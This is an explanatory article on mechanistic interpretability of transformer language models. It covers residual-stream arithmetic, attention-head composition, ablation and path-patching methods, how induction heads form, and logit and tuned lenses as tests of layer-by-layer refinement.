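# The residual stream as a shared channel: how specialised attention heads and gradual refinement fit together in transformers

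## What is the residual stream, and what does a component add to it?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The residual stream is a vector that the network keeps at each position in the text. It starts as a numerical representation of the word at that position, every layer adds something to it, and its final value determines the prediction. All information that passes from one layer to another travels through the stream, which makes it central to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a network's trained weights carry out.

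### From tokens to logits

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, this vector has 768 entries, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the initial value of the stream.

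Twelve layers follow. Each has an attention layer with twelve attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Anything that adds to the stream counts here as a component, whether it is a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron inside an MLP. The vector that a component adds at one position is its write. If h(l) is the stream at some position after l layers, the next layer produces

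h(l+1) = h(l) + (sum of the head outputs) + (MLP output).

Models differ in what the MLP receives as input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the heads write first and the MLP reads the updated stream. In the parallel arrangement, the heads and the MLP all read h(l), so the MLP cannot respond to what the heads of its own layer have just written. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) uses the parallel arrangement mainly for speed, since it needs fewer exchanges between processors, and an earlier codebase had gained 15% in throughput that way.

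Applying the rule at every layer makes the final stream the sum of the embedding and every write. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so it makes 156 writes. An unembedding matrix holds one vector for each vocabulary token, and that vector's dot product with the final stream is the token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually look at the difference between two logits. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this for unfinished sentences whose next word should be a name, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher, on average, than the wrong one. A difference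 of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

### Inside an attention head

The usual description of an attention layer hides the fact that its heads add up. It has the layer stack the result vectors of all heads, r1 to r12, into one long vector and multiply that by an output matrix W_O. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that one can cut W_O into blocks, one for each head, and then

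W_O · (r1, r2, …, r12 stacked) = W_O1·r1 + W_O2·r2 + … + W_O12·r12.

Programmers prefer the left side because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones. The equivalent right side shows that each head adds its own vector independently of the other heads in its layer.

A single head divides further, into a part that determines where it attends and a part that determines what it copies. At position i its write is

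Σ A(i,j) · W_O · W_V · h_j, summed over all positions j up to i,

where h_j is the stream at position j, W_V is the head's value matrix and W_O is now its own output block. The weights A(i,j) come from the query-key half. The head multiplies the stream at i by a query matrix and the stream at each j by a key matrix, takes the dot products, and passes them through a softmax, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The product W_O·W_V is the output-value half: it fixes which features of the stream at j the head picks up and in which directions it writes them at i. Elhage and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment. Run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run each head is a linear function of the stream.

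Wang and colleagues tested the output-value half of a few heads in GPT-2 small by itself. They called these heads name movers. From the end of the example sentence, the heads attend strongly back to "Mary". To check that they would copy any name, the researchers took the stream at a name token after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's output-value matrix and decoded the result through the unembedding. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test didn't use the attention pattern, so the copying comes from the output-value weights.

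An MLP layer's output is also a sum, with one term per neuron. The layer multiplies the stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the resulting activations by an output matrix. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. The input changes only the size and sign of this contribution.

### The stream as a communication channel

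Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all layers communicate. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. Because both operations are linear, multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of any later layer, however many layers lie between them, gives what they call virtual weights. These measure how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote.

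Virtual weights can also be close to zero. A head in these models works with vectors of 64 or 128 entries, while the stream has hundreds or thousands, so the head writes to a subspace with relatively few dimensions. Two heads that use different subspaces can share the stream without interacting. Elhage and colleagues also found that in models with a wide stream, the token embeddings and unembeddings lie mostly in a small fraction of the dimensions. This leaves much of the stream free to hold information other than the current token and the predicted one.

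Room in the stream is still scarce. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream therefore outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and as many again will read from it. Components only add to the stream, so what one writes stays there until a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain components do this. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and some heads attend mainly to the current token and write back a negated copy of what they read. They call this memory management and acknowledge that the deletion may happen only on certain inputs. Such weights show that a component could clear space, but not that clearing space is its function.

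### Where the additive picture breaks down

A sum of writes is not a sum of independent computations. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two attention layers, simplified until each layer is a single matrix, W1 and then W2. If x is the embedding, the second layer reads x + xW1, and the final stream is

x + xW1 + xW2 + xW1W2.

The second layer writes the last term, but the term depends on both layers. If we credit each write only to the layer that made it, we miss the first layer's contribution to this term. The number of such chained terms grows quickly with depth, and GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The expansion is more complicated in a real model, because an earlier write can also change where a later head attends, and because the MLPs are nonlinear.

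LayerNorm causes a different problem. Before each attention layer and MLP, and once more before the unembedding, the model rescales a copy of the stream:

LN(h) = γ · (h − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of h, and γ and β are learned. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean. Everything here except the division by σ is a fixed linear operation, and one can absorb it into the neighbouring weights. But σ depends on the whole stream. A component that makes a large write raises σ and so shrinks the contribution of every other component, and deleting that write enlarges them again, which is one source of what later sections call self-repair.

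Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters. For each head in GPT-2 small, they computed its contribution to the correct token's logit twice, once with σ held at its recorded value and once with σ recomputed after subtracting the head's write. Over 1,000 sequences, the two results differed by 49% of the average size of the effect. They then replaced the LayerNorms with fixed scalings one at a time, fine-tuning the model between replacements. The discrepancy fell to zero because this makes the final step linear. All four sizes of GPT-2 could be converted this way with only a small rise in loss on text similar to their training data. LayerNorm therefore seems to do little for the model's predictions, even though it can badly distort estimates of each head's contribution.

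### Measuring what a write does

A component's direct effect on an output logit is the amount that its write adds through the unembedding, without passing through later components. In a toy stream with two dimensions, if a head writes (2, −1) and the unembedding vector for "Mary" is (3, 2), the direct effect on the "Mary" logit is 2×3 + (−1)×2 = 4, before division by σ. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) calculate it this way in *The Hydra Effect*, with σ fixed at its value in the original run.

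The total effect of a component is the change in the logit when we alter its output and let every later component recompute. Subtracting the direct effect gives the indirect effect, which passes through later components. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes a simple way to measure the direct effect by running the model to the end and replacing the component's output only in the final stream, just before the last normalisation, where the change can't affect any later component.

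To find a component's total effect, one has to replace its output, and the types of ablation differ in what they replace it with. Zero ablation uses zeros. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy and suspected that later components rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant, which zero ablation removes. They preferred mean ablation, which uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Their reference sentences had three unrelated names, so the average still encoded that a name was present but not which one. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other input.

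Researchers still use different types of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation and checks the results with mean ablation, while *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using a constant fitted to the task. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend resampling because it tends to keep activations closer to values the model normally produces. Resampling also lets researchers choose which difference between prompts to test. For example, replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that handle the landmark, but not those that would behave the same way for any English sentence about a place.

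Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that ablating one component at a time can miss components that matter. If a later component C needs both A and B, ablating either one breaks the behaviour, so both appear important. If C can do its job with either A or B alone, ablating just one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. The reverse experiment starts from the altered input and restores one component's original output. It can identify A and B when either is enough, but not when C needs both.

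Path patching can show which later component used a write, which these ablations cannot, because it changes the write for one chosen receiver only. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique, first run the model on the original sentence and on a version with other names. In a third run, on the original sentence, they replace the sending head's output with its output from the altered version, hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record the resulting input to the receiver. In a fourth run, they insert only that input and let everything after it recompute. With the final stream as the receiver, three heads in layers 9 and 10 of GPT-2 small (counting from 0) pushed strongly towards the correct name, and two heads in the last two layers pushed against it. Because the MLPs recompute during the third run, "direct" here includes routes that pass through an MLP, which is looser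 than the definition above.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the input. For two layers f0 and f1, the output becomes

f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0,

where all four x's are normally the same. To test whether f1 needs what f0 wrote, one changes x3 and leaves the other three alone.

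On the circuit reading, identifiable components do specific jobs and pass their results to one another through the stream. An induction head, for example, uses what an earlier head wrote to the stream to continue a repeated sequence. On the refinement reading, which the literature calls iterative inference, the stream holds a current estimate of the output, and each layer improves it. Both readings describe the same additions to the same vector. The puzzle is how an addition can carry information that one particular later component needs while also making a small correction to an estimate that all the layers share.

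## How does an induction head work through additive writes?

If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and the current token is A, an induction head raises the predicted probability of B. It can do this because a head in an earlier layer has already added information to the stream at B's position. The two heads are the standard example of components that communicate through the residual stream.

### The mechanism, position by position

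Suppose a text has "Mrs" at position 5, "Dursley" at position 6 and "Mrs" again at position 20, with each word being one token. At position 20, the model has to predict the next token.

Before the first layer, the stream at position 6 holds the embedding of "Dursley" and nothing about the word before it. A previous-token head then attends from position 6 to position 5, and its output-value matrix copies the identity of "Mrs" into the stream at position 6. The copy occupies different directions from those of an ordinary token embedding, so a later component can distinguish "this token is Mrs" from "the token before this one was Mrs". Leaving out position information and all other writes, the stream at position 6 is now

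h_6 = e(Dursley) + P·e(Mrs),

where e(·) is a token's embedding and P is the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. The head does the same at every other position.

The induction head sits in a later layer and does its work at position 20. Its query there comes from the current token, "Mrs". Its key matrix reads the directions in which the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 6 represents "preceded by Mrs" and not "Dursley". The part of the attention score that matters is

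(W_Q·e(Mrs)) · (W_K·P·e(Mrs)).

Training has shaped these matrices so that the score is high when the two tokens are the same and low otherwise. The softmax therefore puts most of the head's attention on position 6. Elhage and colleagues explain that the keys have shifted by one token, so a search for "Mrs" finds the word after it.

The induction head's output-value matrix then reads the other part of the stream at position 6, the embedding of "Dursley". It writes a vector at position 20 that points towards the unembedding vector of "Dursley", which raises that word's logit. The first write, at position 6, therefore affects where the induction head attends, and this second write affects the prediction. When the current token has not appeared before, the head attends to the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

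A standard transformer needs two layers for this. An attention score depends only on the streams at the two positions it connects, and in the first layer the stream at position 6 contains no information about "Mrs". A second head in the same layer can't add it, because all the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them has written. One-layer models can do a cruder kind of copying, in which a head attends from "Mrs" to any earlier word that often follows "Mrs" in the training data, but this fails when the pairing is new.

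### Three ways for heads to compose

Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because what the earlier head writes enters the later head's key. In Q-composition it enters the query, and in V-composition it enters the value. K- and Q-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. Two heads joined by V-composition behave like one additional head, whose attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns and whose output-value matrix is the product of their output-value matrices. For example, two previous-token heads joined by V-composition would carry information forward by two positions.

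Different circuits can produce the same induction behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a circuit in GPT-2 that uses Q-composition. An earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies the first one's position, 5, into the stream at position 20. The induction head uses this information in its query, shifts the position forward by one, and attends to position 6. In this circuit, the earlier head writes to the stream at the second "Mrs" rather than at "Dursley". The circuit works only in models that add position information to the stream, as GPT-2 does. Finding induction behaviour therefore doesn't by itself show which write made it possible.

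### Two claims in one circuit

This account contains two claims. The specialisation claim is that a given component does the same identifiable job across many inputs. The dependence claim is that a later component needs what a particular earlier component writes to the residual stream to do its job. These names are not standard terms.

The heads in the induction circuit are specialised, and the later head depends on the earlier one. The previous-token head copies the preceding token whatever it is, and the induction head matches and copies for any tokens A and B. Without the earlier write, the induction head would have nothing to match. Specialisation and dependence could each occur without the other. A copying head in a one-layer model does an identifiable job and depends on no earlier head, while a late head in a deeper model could rely on an early one but do something different on every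 kind of text. Researchers can test specialisation by observing one head on many inputs, but to test dependence they have to change the earlier write and see how the later head's behaviour changes.

### Evidence from small models

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers and no MLPs. For each pair of heads in different layers, they measured the size of the virtual weights into the later head's query, key and value, relative to the matrices that make up those weights. The first-layer head that stood out attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads read its output through their keys. The researchers then gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary language statistics don't help with such a sequence, yet these second-layer heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's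 earlier copy.

The weights provided another check. If a matrix maps tokens to themselves, most of its eigenvalues should be positive, since a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the score of that same combination. An induction head needs one such matrix for matching and another for copying, and all the induction heads scored close to the maximum on both. The check was not circular, because Elhage and colleagues had picked out the heads by the size of their composition, which doesn't determine the sign of the eigenvalues. However, the check was not conclusive, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it ought to copy.

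They described the induction heads as "totally reliant" on the previous-token head, but a bug in their code had distorted the composition measurements. Corrected measurements later showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, though the previous-token head was as important as before.

### How far the evidence reaches into large models

Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They used "in-context learning" to mean that tokens late in a text are easier to predict than early ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters.

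"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" could not take apart the weights of models with MLPs, so it defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. This definition works at any scale, but it doesn't specify which earlier heads an induction head uses. It can therefore test the specialisation claim, but the dependence claim needs other evidence.

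In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. Olsson and colleagues also compared predictions before and after the change on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The model became better at predicting names it had already seen, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had twice been followed by "Dursley". Both results are what one would expect from heads that copy whether or not copying helps.

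Timing alone can't establish a cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

new k_j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1),

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, a head's key can contain the preceding token without any help from an earlier layer. If induction heads need two layers only to get that information, one layer should now be enough. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. This is good evidence for what the previous-token head contributes, because the researchers supplied the same information by another route and the behaviour followed.

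They also ablated heads in the small models, and removing the induction heads sharply reduced in-context learning. A later section takes up such ablations in trained language models. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence themselves, separating the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning from the claim that they account for most of it:

| | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
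|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the large models, so their case there rested on timing, examples of individual heads and resemblance to small models. They thought the most serious alternative was that larger models form other kinds of composing heads at the same moment, and that these together matter more than the induction heads. They also considered their case stronger for the abrupt change than for the end of training, since the mechanism could later change while the total amount of in-context learning stayed the same.

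A head can specialise in one job, and depend on an earlier head to do it, even if it accounts for only a small part of what the model learns from context. The examples from the largest model matter more here, because they complicate the idea that a head has a single job. One head that passed the random-token test also translated. When the same text appeared in English, French and German, the head attended to the word in the earlier version that corresponded to what should come next. Another recognised lines built on the same template, so at "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird". It put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions.

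These heads can be described broadly as finding an earlier context like the current one and promoting something like what followed it. This description covers random tokens, translation and templates, whereas "copy the token that followed an earlier match" is too narrow. However, the broader description is harder to refute, because almost any two contexts are alike in some respect. We can test the claim that such heads are specialised only if we specify in advance what counts as alike.

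### Several heads with the same job

The simple account has one previous-token head and one induction head. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found a less tidy arrangement even in a very small model. The model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Every training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters, whose label the model had to give. Labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them did not help. For a while the model only guessed between the two labels in the sequence and scored 50%. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%.

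All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. The strongest reached 98% accuracy when it was the only one left on, and the other seven together reached about 98% without it. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference. When Singh and colleagues switched the heads on one after another, the loss fell each time, as expected if each head adds to the correct logit. When they trained the model with only one working head in the second layer, it still learned the task, but more slowly. They suggest that the extra heads mainly speed up learning.

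Three of the first-layer heads were previous-token heads. To find out what the second layer took from them, Singh and colleagues ablated them in two ways. In one, they held the second layer's attention patterns at their original values, so that only the content it copied could change. In the other, they held the value vectors fixed, so that only the patterns could change. They then did the same with the other five first-layer heads:

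| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with patterns held | Accuracy with values held |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads therefore helped the second layer find the right position and contributed almost nothing to what it copied. The other five heads helped determine what it copied, through V-composition, and contributed almost nothing to finding the position. V-composition had played little part in the small model that Elhage and colleagues analysed. When Singh and colleagues cut the direct route from all the first-layer heads to the output but left the second layer's inputs intact, accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. By the end of training, the first layer's writes affected accuracy almost entirely through the second layer.

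This is some of the clearest support for the dependence claim, but at the level of groups of heads. When the researchers left on only one head in each layer, several combinations still beat guessing. One previous-token head could serve three different induction heads, and the strongest induction head could use any of the three previous-token heads. An induction head in this model needs a write that identifies the preceding token, but more than one head can provide it, so the word "particular" in the dependence claim is too strong. Ablating the previous-token heads one at a time would have hidden much of this, the risk Heimersheim and Nanda warned about.

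Singh and colleagues also asked whether the weaker induction heads exist to correct the strongest head's errors. All the heads are in the same layer, so any correcting would be done by heads that form later in training, not heads later in the network. If the idea were right, the weaker heads should do especially well on the 1,553 of 78,400 sequences that the strongest head got wrong when acting by itself. They did worse on these than on the rest, which suggests that the sequences were just hard. Another test supported the idea. When every head was given a perfect attention pattern, the strongest head made more errors in copying two of the five labels, and two other heads copied those labels almost perfectly. But only one head showed the expected advantage on the sequences that the strongest head had got wrong, and the researchers judged the evidence inconclusive.

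### How the circuit forms

The abrupt drop in loss would make sense if the circuit consists of parts that are useless by themselves. Singh and colleagues illustrated this with a model whose output is a product, a·b·c. The gradient for a is proportional to b·c, so while all three are near zero, none of them changes much. Once they have grown a little, each speeds up the growth of the others. To find such parts in the real circuit, they fixed some of its steps at their ideal behaviour from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. They identified three parts: the first layer's copying of the previous token, the induction head's matching, and the induction head's copying of the label to the output. Label copying by itself improved smoothly, and matching almost as smoothly. Adding more kinds of character to the data delayed matching, while adding more labels delayed label copying.

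Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the order in which the parts appear. Their model has two layers with one head each, and it appends each head's output to the stream instead of adding it. They regard this as equivalent to a stream so wide that different writes hardly overlap. They proved that if the weights start at zero and the data is suitably symmetrical, training can move the weights in only 19 directions, however large the model is. Three of these were large at the end of training, and they correspond closely to the three parts that Singh and colleagues had found.

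With only those three left to learn, and under further simplifying assumptions, Muşat and colleagues proved that copying to the output always comes first, matching second and attention to the previous token last. For a context of N pairs, copying takes a time proportional to N, and the other two take a time proportional to N². The reasons are instructive:

- An untrained attention layer returns an average of everything in the context. The average contains the correct label, so passing it to the output already lowers the loss.
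- Untrained attention in the first layer also gives each label a faint trace of the item before it. The trace is strongest at that label, because later positions average over more tokens. This is enough for the second layer to begin matching.
- Once matching works, the model gains a great deal from a sharper trace, and attention to the previous token develops quickly.

In this model, the second layer begins to read the first layer's write before the first layer has a proper previous-token head. The dependence between the two heads develops as both layers train, and the second layer's reliance on the write helps to create the previous-token head that supplies it.

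Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extended the theory to a wider family of tasks, including matching on longer phrases and following a chain of several pairs, and to models with several heads per layer and an ordinary additive stream. They again found that a small set of interpretable directions can describe training. They proved that a model that starts within this set stays there, but the evidence that other models move towards it is only experimental. The statistics of the data determined whether a model learned to use its context or memorised fixed associations. Where several induction circuits could solve the task, the random initial weights determined which one the model learned, and a small change in those weights could change the result. This helps explain why researchers have found more than one wiring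 for the same behaviour. All of this work uses synthetic tasks, and nobody can yet use it to predict which heads in a large language model will become induction heads.

### Is a single head the right unit?

All the results so far describe the jobs of individual attention heads. But a model may need to move many more kinds of information than it has heads, and it could spread each kind over a combination of heads. In *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary update from 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported evidence that this happens. They trained a replacement for an attention layer of an 18-layer transformer. The replacement had 100,000 features, each of which moves one kind of information and is active on relatively few inputs. Each feature could use its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns.

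They compared this with a version in which every feature had to use a single head. For the same error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features were harder to interpret because many attended between words with no apparent connection. Features were also spread across layers. Decomposing the value vectors of two layers together took about half as many active features as decomposing each layer separately.

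The comparison favours the version that lets a feature use several heads, because a feature that uses one head is a special case of it. That version should do somewhat better even if most features did belong to one head. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its direction, and a factor of two to four is large. However, the estimate comes from a trained approximation of one layer in one model, and Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

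This objection is weaker for induction than for most behaviours. The features that performed induction relied mainly on heads already known as induction heads, and many of these features used nearly identical mixtures of heads. A known induction head is therefore still a reasonable unit for studying induction, though it may share the work with other heads and take part in other features. For attention in general, the specialisation claim has to be about features rather than heads, meaning that some combination of heads does the same identifiable job across many inputs. A head that seems to have no clear job may be contributing to several jobs.

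The dependence claim would have to carry over too, and the new methods help less with it. K-composition works by changing attention patterns, but the replacement layer takes its patterns from the original model, so it can't show which earlier writes produced them. Jermyn and colleagues call this their biggest remaining question. In a first attempt to answer it, they decomposed queries and keys into matching pairs of features. About a thousand induction features, including some that matched surnames or words for directions, made nearly all of the contribution, but the method did not yet reproduce the original patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active features.

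## What does it mean to say that layers refine an estimate?

Specialisation and dependence belong to the circuit reading. The refinement reading, on which each layer improves an estimate of the output, combines three other claims, whose names are again not standard terms:

- Convergence: predictions decoded from the stream get closer to the final output with depth.
- Descent: each layer's write points, on average, in a direction that lowers the loss. The loss is a measure of error, and it is lower the more probability the model gives to the correct token.
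- Interchangeability: nearby layers re-estimate the same quantity, so one can remove, swap or repeat them at little cost.

Each claim could be true without the others. A network could approach its final output steadily even though every layer does a different job and none could replace its neighbour. A write can also point in a direction that lowers the loss, yet raise the loss because it is so large that it overshoots.

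### Origins in image networks

The idea comes from residual networks, or ResNets, which are image classifiers built from blocks that each add their output to a running representation. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposed that successive blocks in a group estimate the same features. If the first block roughly detects simple shapes, the rest of the group makes that detection more accurate. The paper argued that the usual view at the time, that each layer of a deep network computes something more abstract than the layer before, couldn't explain why other researchers had been able to remove or shuffle blocks of a trained ResNet with little harm.

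They stated this as a condition on averages. Let a(i,k) be the value of feature i after block k, and A(i) the value it is converging to. Then, averaged over all inputs,

mean of [a(i,k) − A(i)] = 0.

Each block's estimate may be wrong for a particular image, but the errors cancel out over many images. Greff and colleagues tested this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet. The average error was close to zero in three of the network's four groups of blocks, but in the last group the blocks underestimated the final values. In every group, the spread of the errors shrank from block to block.

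The condition is weaker than it looks, because it holds whenever each block's write averages to zero over the inputs. Suppose a block adds 1 to a feature for every cat and subtracts 1 for every dog, and cats and dogs are equally common. Its average write is zero, even if no earlier block could tell the two animals apart. The shrinking spread is also unsurprising. If A(i) is the feature's value at the end of the group, the error at any block is the negative of the sum of the remaining writes. This sum has fewer terms at each step, so its spread would shrink even if the writes were independent random numbers.

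Greff and colleagues also limited their claim to blocks within a group, which they called a stage. A new level of representation begins where the network's dimensions change. A transformer's stream has the same width throughout, so the architecture doesn't mark where one estimate stops and another starts, although a later section discusses a proposal that divides the layers into four stages. Researchers who apply the idea to language models often treat the next-token prediction as the target of every layer, which is a stronger claim than the original.

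### Decoding a prediction at every layer

To test the convergence claim, one needs a way to turn an intermediate stream into a prediction. The simplest is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U directly:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LN(h_ℓ) · W_U,

where h_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ. This amounts to a zero ablation of every later layer at once. In GPT-2, the decoded predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one.

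*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens often failed on other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction was often the current token rather than a plausible next one.

The logit lens is also biased. On average over a dataset, it gives some tokens too much probability and others too little. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average predictions of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differed by only 0.0068 bits.

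Bias matters because a good estimate should not change in a predictable direction. If we know in advance that later layers will lower the probability of some token, the current estimate should already be lower. The biased predictions therefore can't be a series of reasonable updates on new evidence. One possible cause of the bias is that later writes do not average to zero, so leaving them out removes a constant that the unembedding relies on. Wang and colleagues had the same worry about zero ablation.

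The tuned lens corrects for this. It adds a learned vector b_ℓ in place of the missing constant, and a learned matrix A_ℓ that translates the directions used at layer ℓ into those the unembedding expects:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ · h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained A_ℓ and b_ℓ separately for each layer to minimise the KL divergence between the decoded prediction and the model's final output. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. Its predictions tended to improve with each layer and converge smoothly on the final output.

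Pythia 12B also converged faster on some questions than on others, and it tended to need more layers for questions it had taken longer to learn. For each question, Belrose and colleagues compared the layer after which the model's top answer stopped changing with the point in training after which its answer stopped changing. The two were positively correlated on all eleven tasks, with coefficients between 0.16 and 0.66.

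### What a trained lens can hide

A lens trained to match the final output will use anything in the stream that helps predict that output. Suppose a model answers a question in two steps, by finding an intermediate result and then using it to look up the answer. If the intermediate result largely determines the answer, the lens can learn to do the second step itself. The lens's prediction would then move towards the answer before the model had looked it up.

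In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that on prompts requiring unstated intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output instead of showing those steps. They considered it less useful than the logit lens for inspecting a model's internal computation.

The tuned lens can also make progress look smoother because each layer adds to a stream that already contains all the earlier writes. Unless the new writes obscure the old ones, the best prediction that a linear map can extract from the stream will tend to improve with depth. Smooth convergence under the tuned lens therefore shows that information about the output accumulates, but it does not show that the stream holds a prediction at every layer.

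Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens uses features that the model doesn't. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they looked for the directions with the most influence on the lens's prediction. They replaced the stream's value along each direction with its average and measured the effect on the model's output. The effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that affected the lens also affected the model. The lens therefore probably doesn't rely on features irrelevant to the model. But a direction that encodes an intermediate result would pass the same test, because it would also affect both the lens and the model.

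### Guesses that later layers overturn

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to read the early predictions of four open models on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens in the corpus more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the last layer. The model had replaced about 80% of these common-token predictions by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess then refine". In their account, early layers predict frequent words because they lack context, and later layers replace them with words that fit.

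A trained lens might produce this pattern even if the model is not guessing. If the stream held no information about the next token, the lens could do no better than output the model's average prediction, in which common tokens rank highest. Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument about the model itself, that without context it can do no better than predict from word frequencies. They also ran checks on the lens to confirm that their results reflect the information in the early layers. However, the lens would produce much the same output from a stream that contains a guess as from one that contains very little information.

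According to the tuned lens, models answering multiple-choice questions first bring the valid answers (A, B, C and D) to the top of the ranking and only later choose among them. Gupta and colleagues tested this with an experiment that does not depend on the lens. They ran Pythia 6.9B on a sentiment question whose valid answers were "positive" and "negative", then copied the residual stream at the position where the answer would appear into the same layer of a run on an A-to-D question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it after a transition point in the middle layers. The transition came at about the depth the lens had indicated.

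This is good evidence for two phases, but it is less clear that the second refines the first. Narrowing the vocabulary to four letters does improve the prediction, but the experiment doesn't show whether this is a first estimate that the second phase refines or a separate job, done by components that detect what kind of answer the prompt calls for.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, divide the process into three phases. They trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they identified the directions in the stream that the lens's learned matrix corrects most strongly, and measured how similar these were to the next layer's directions. The similarity rose, levelled off and then fell. On average, these phases took up 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers.

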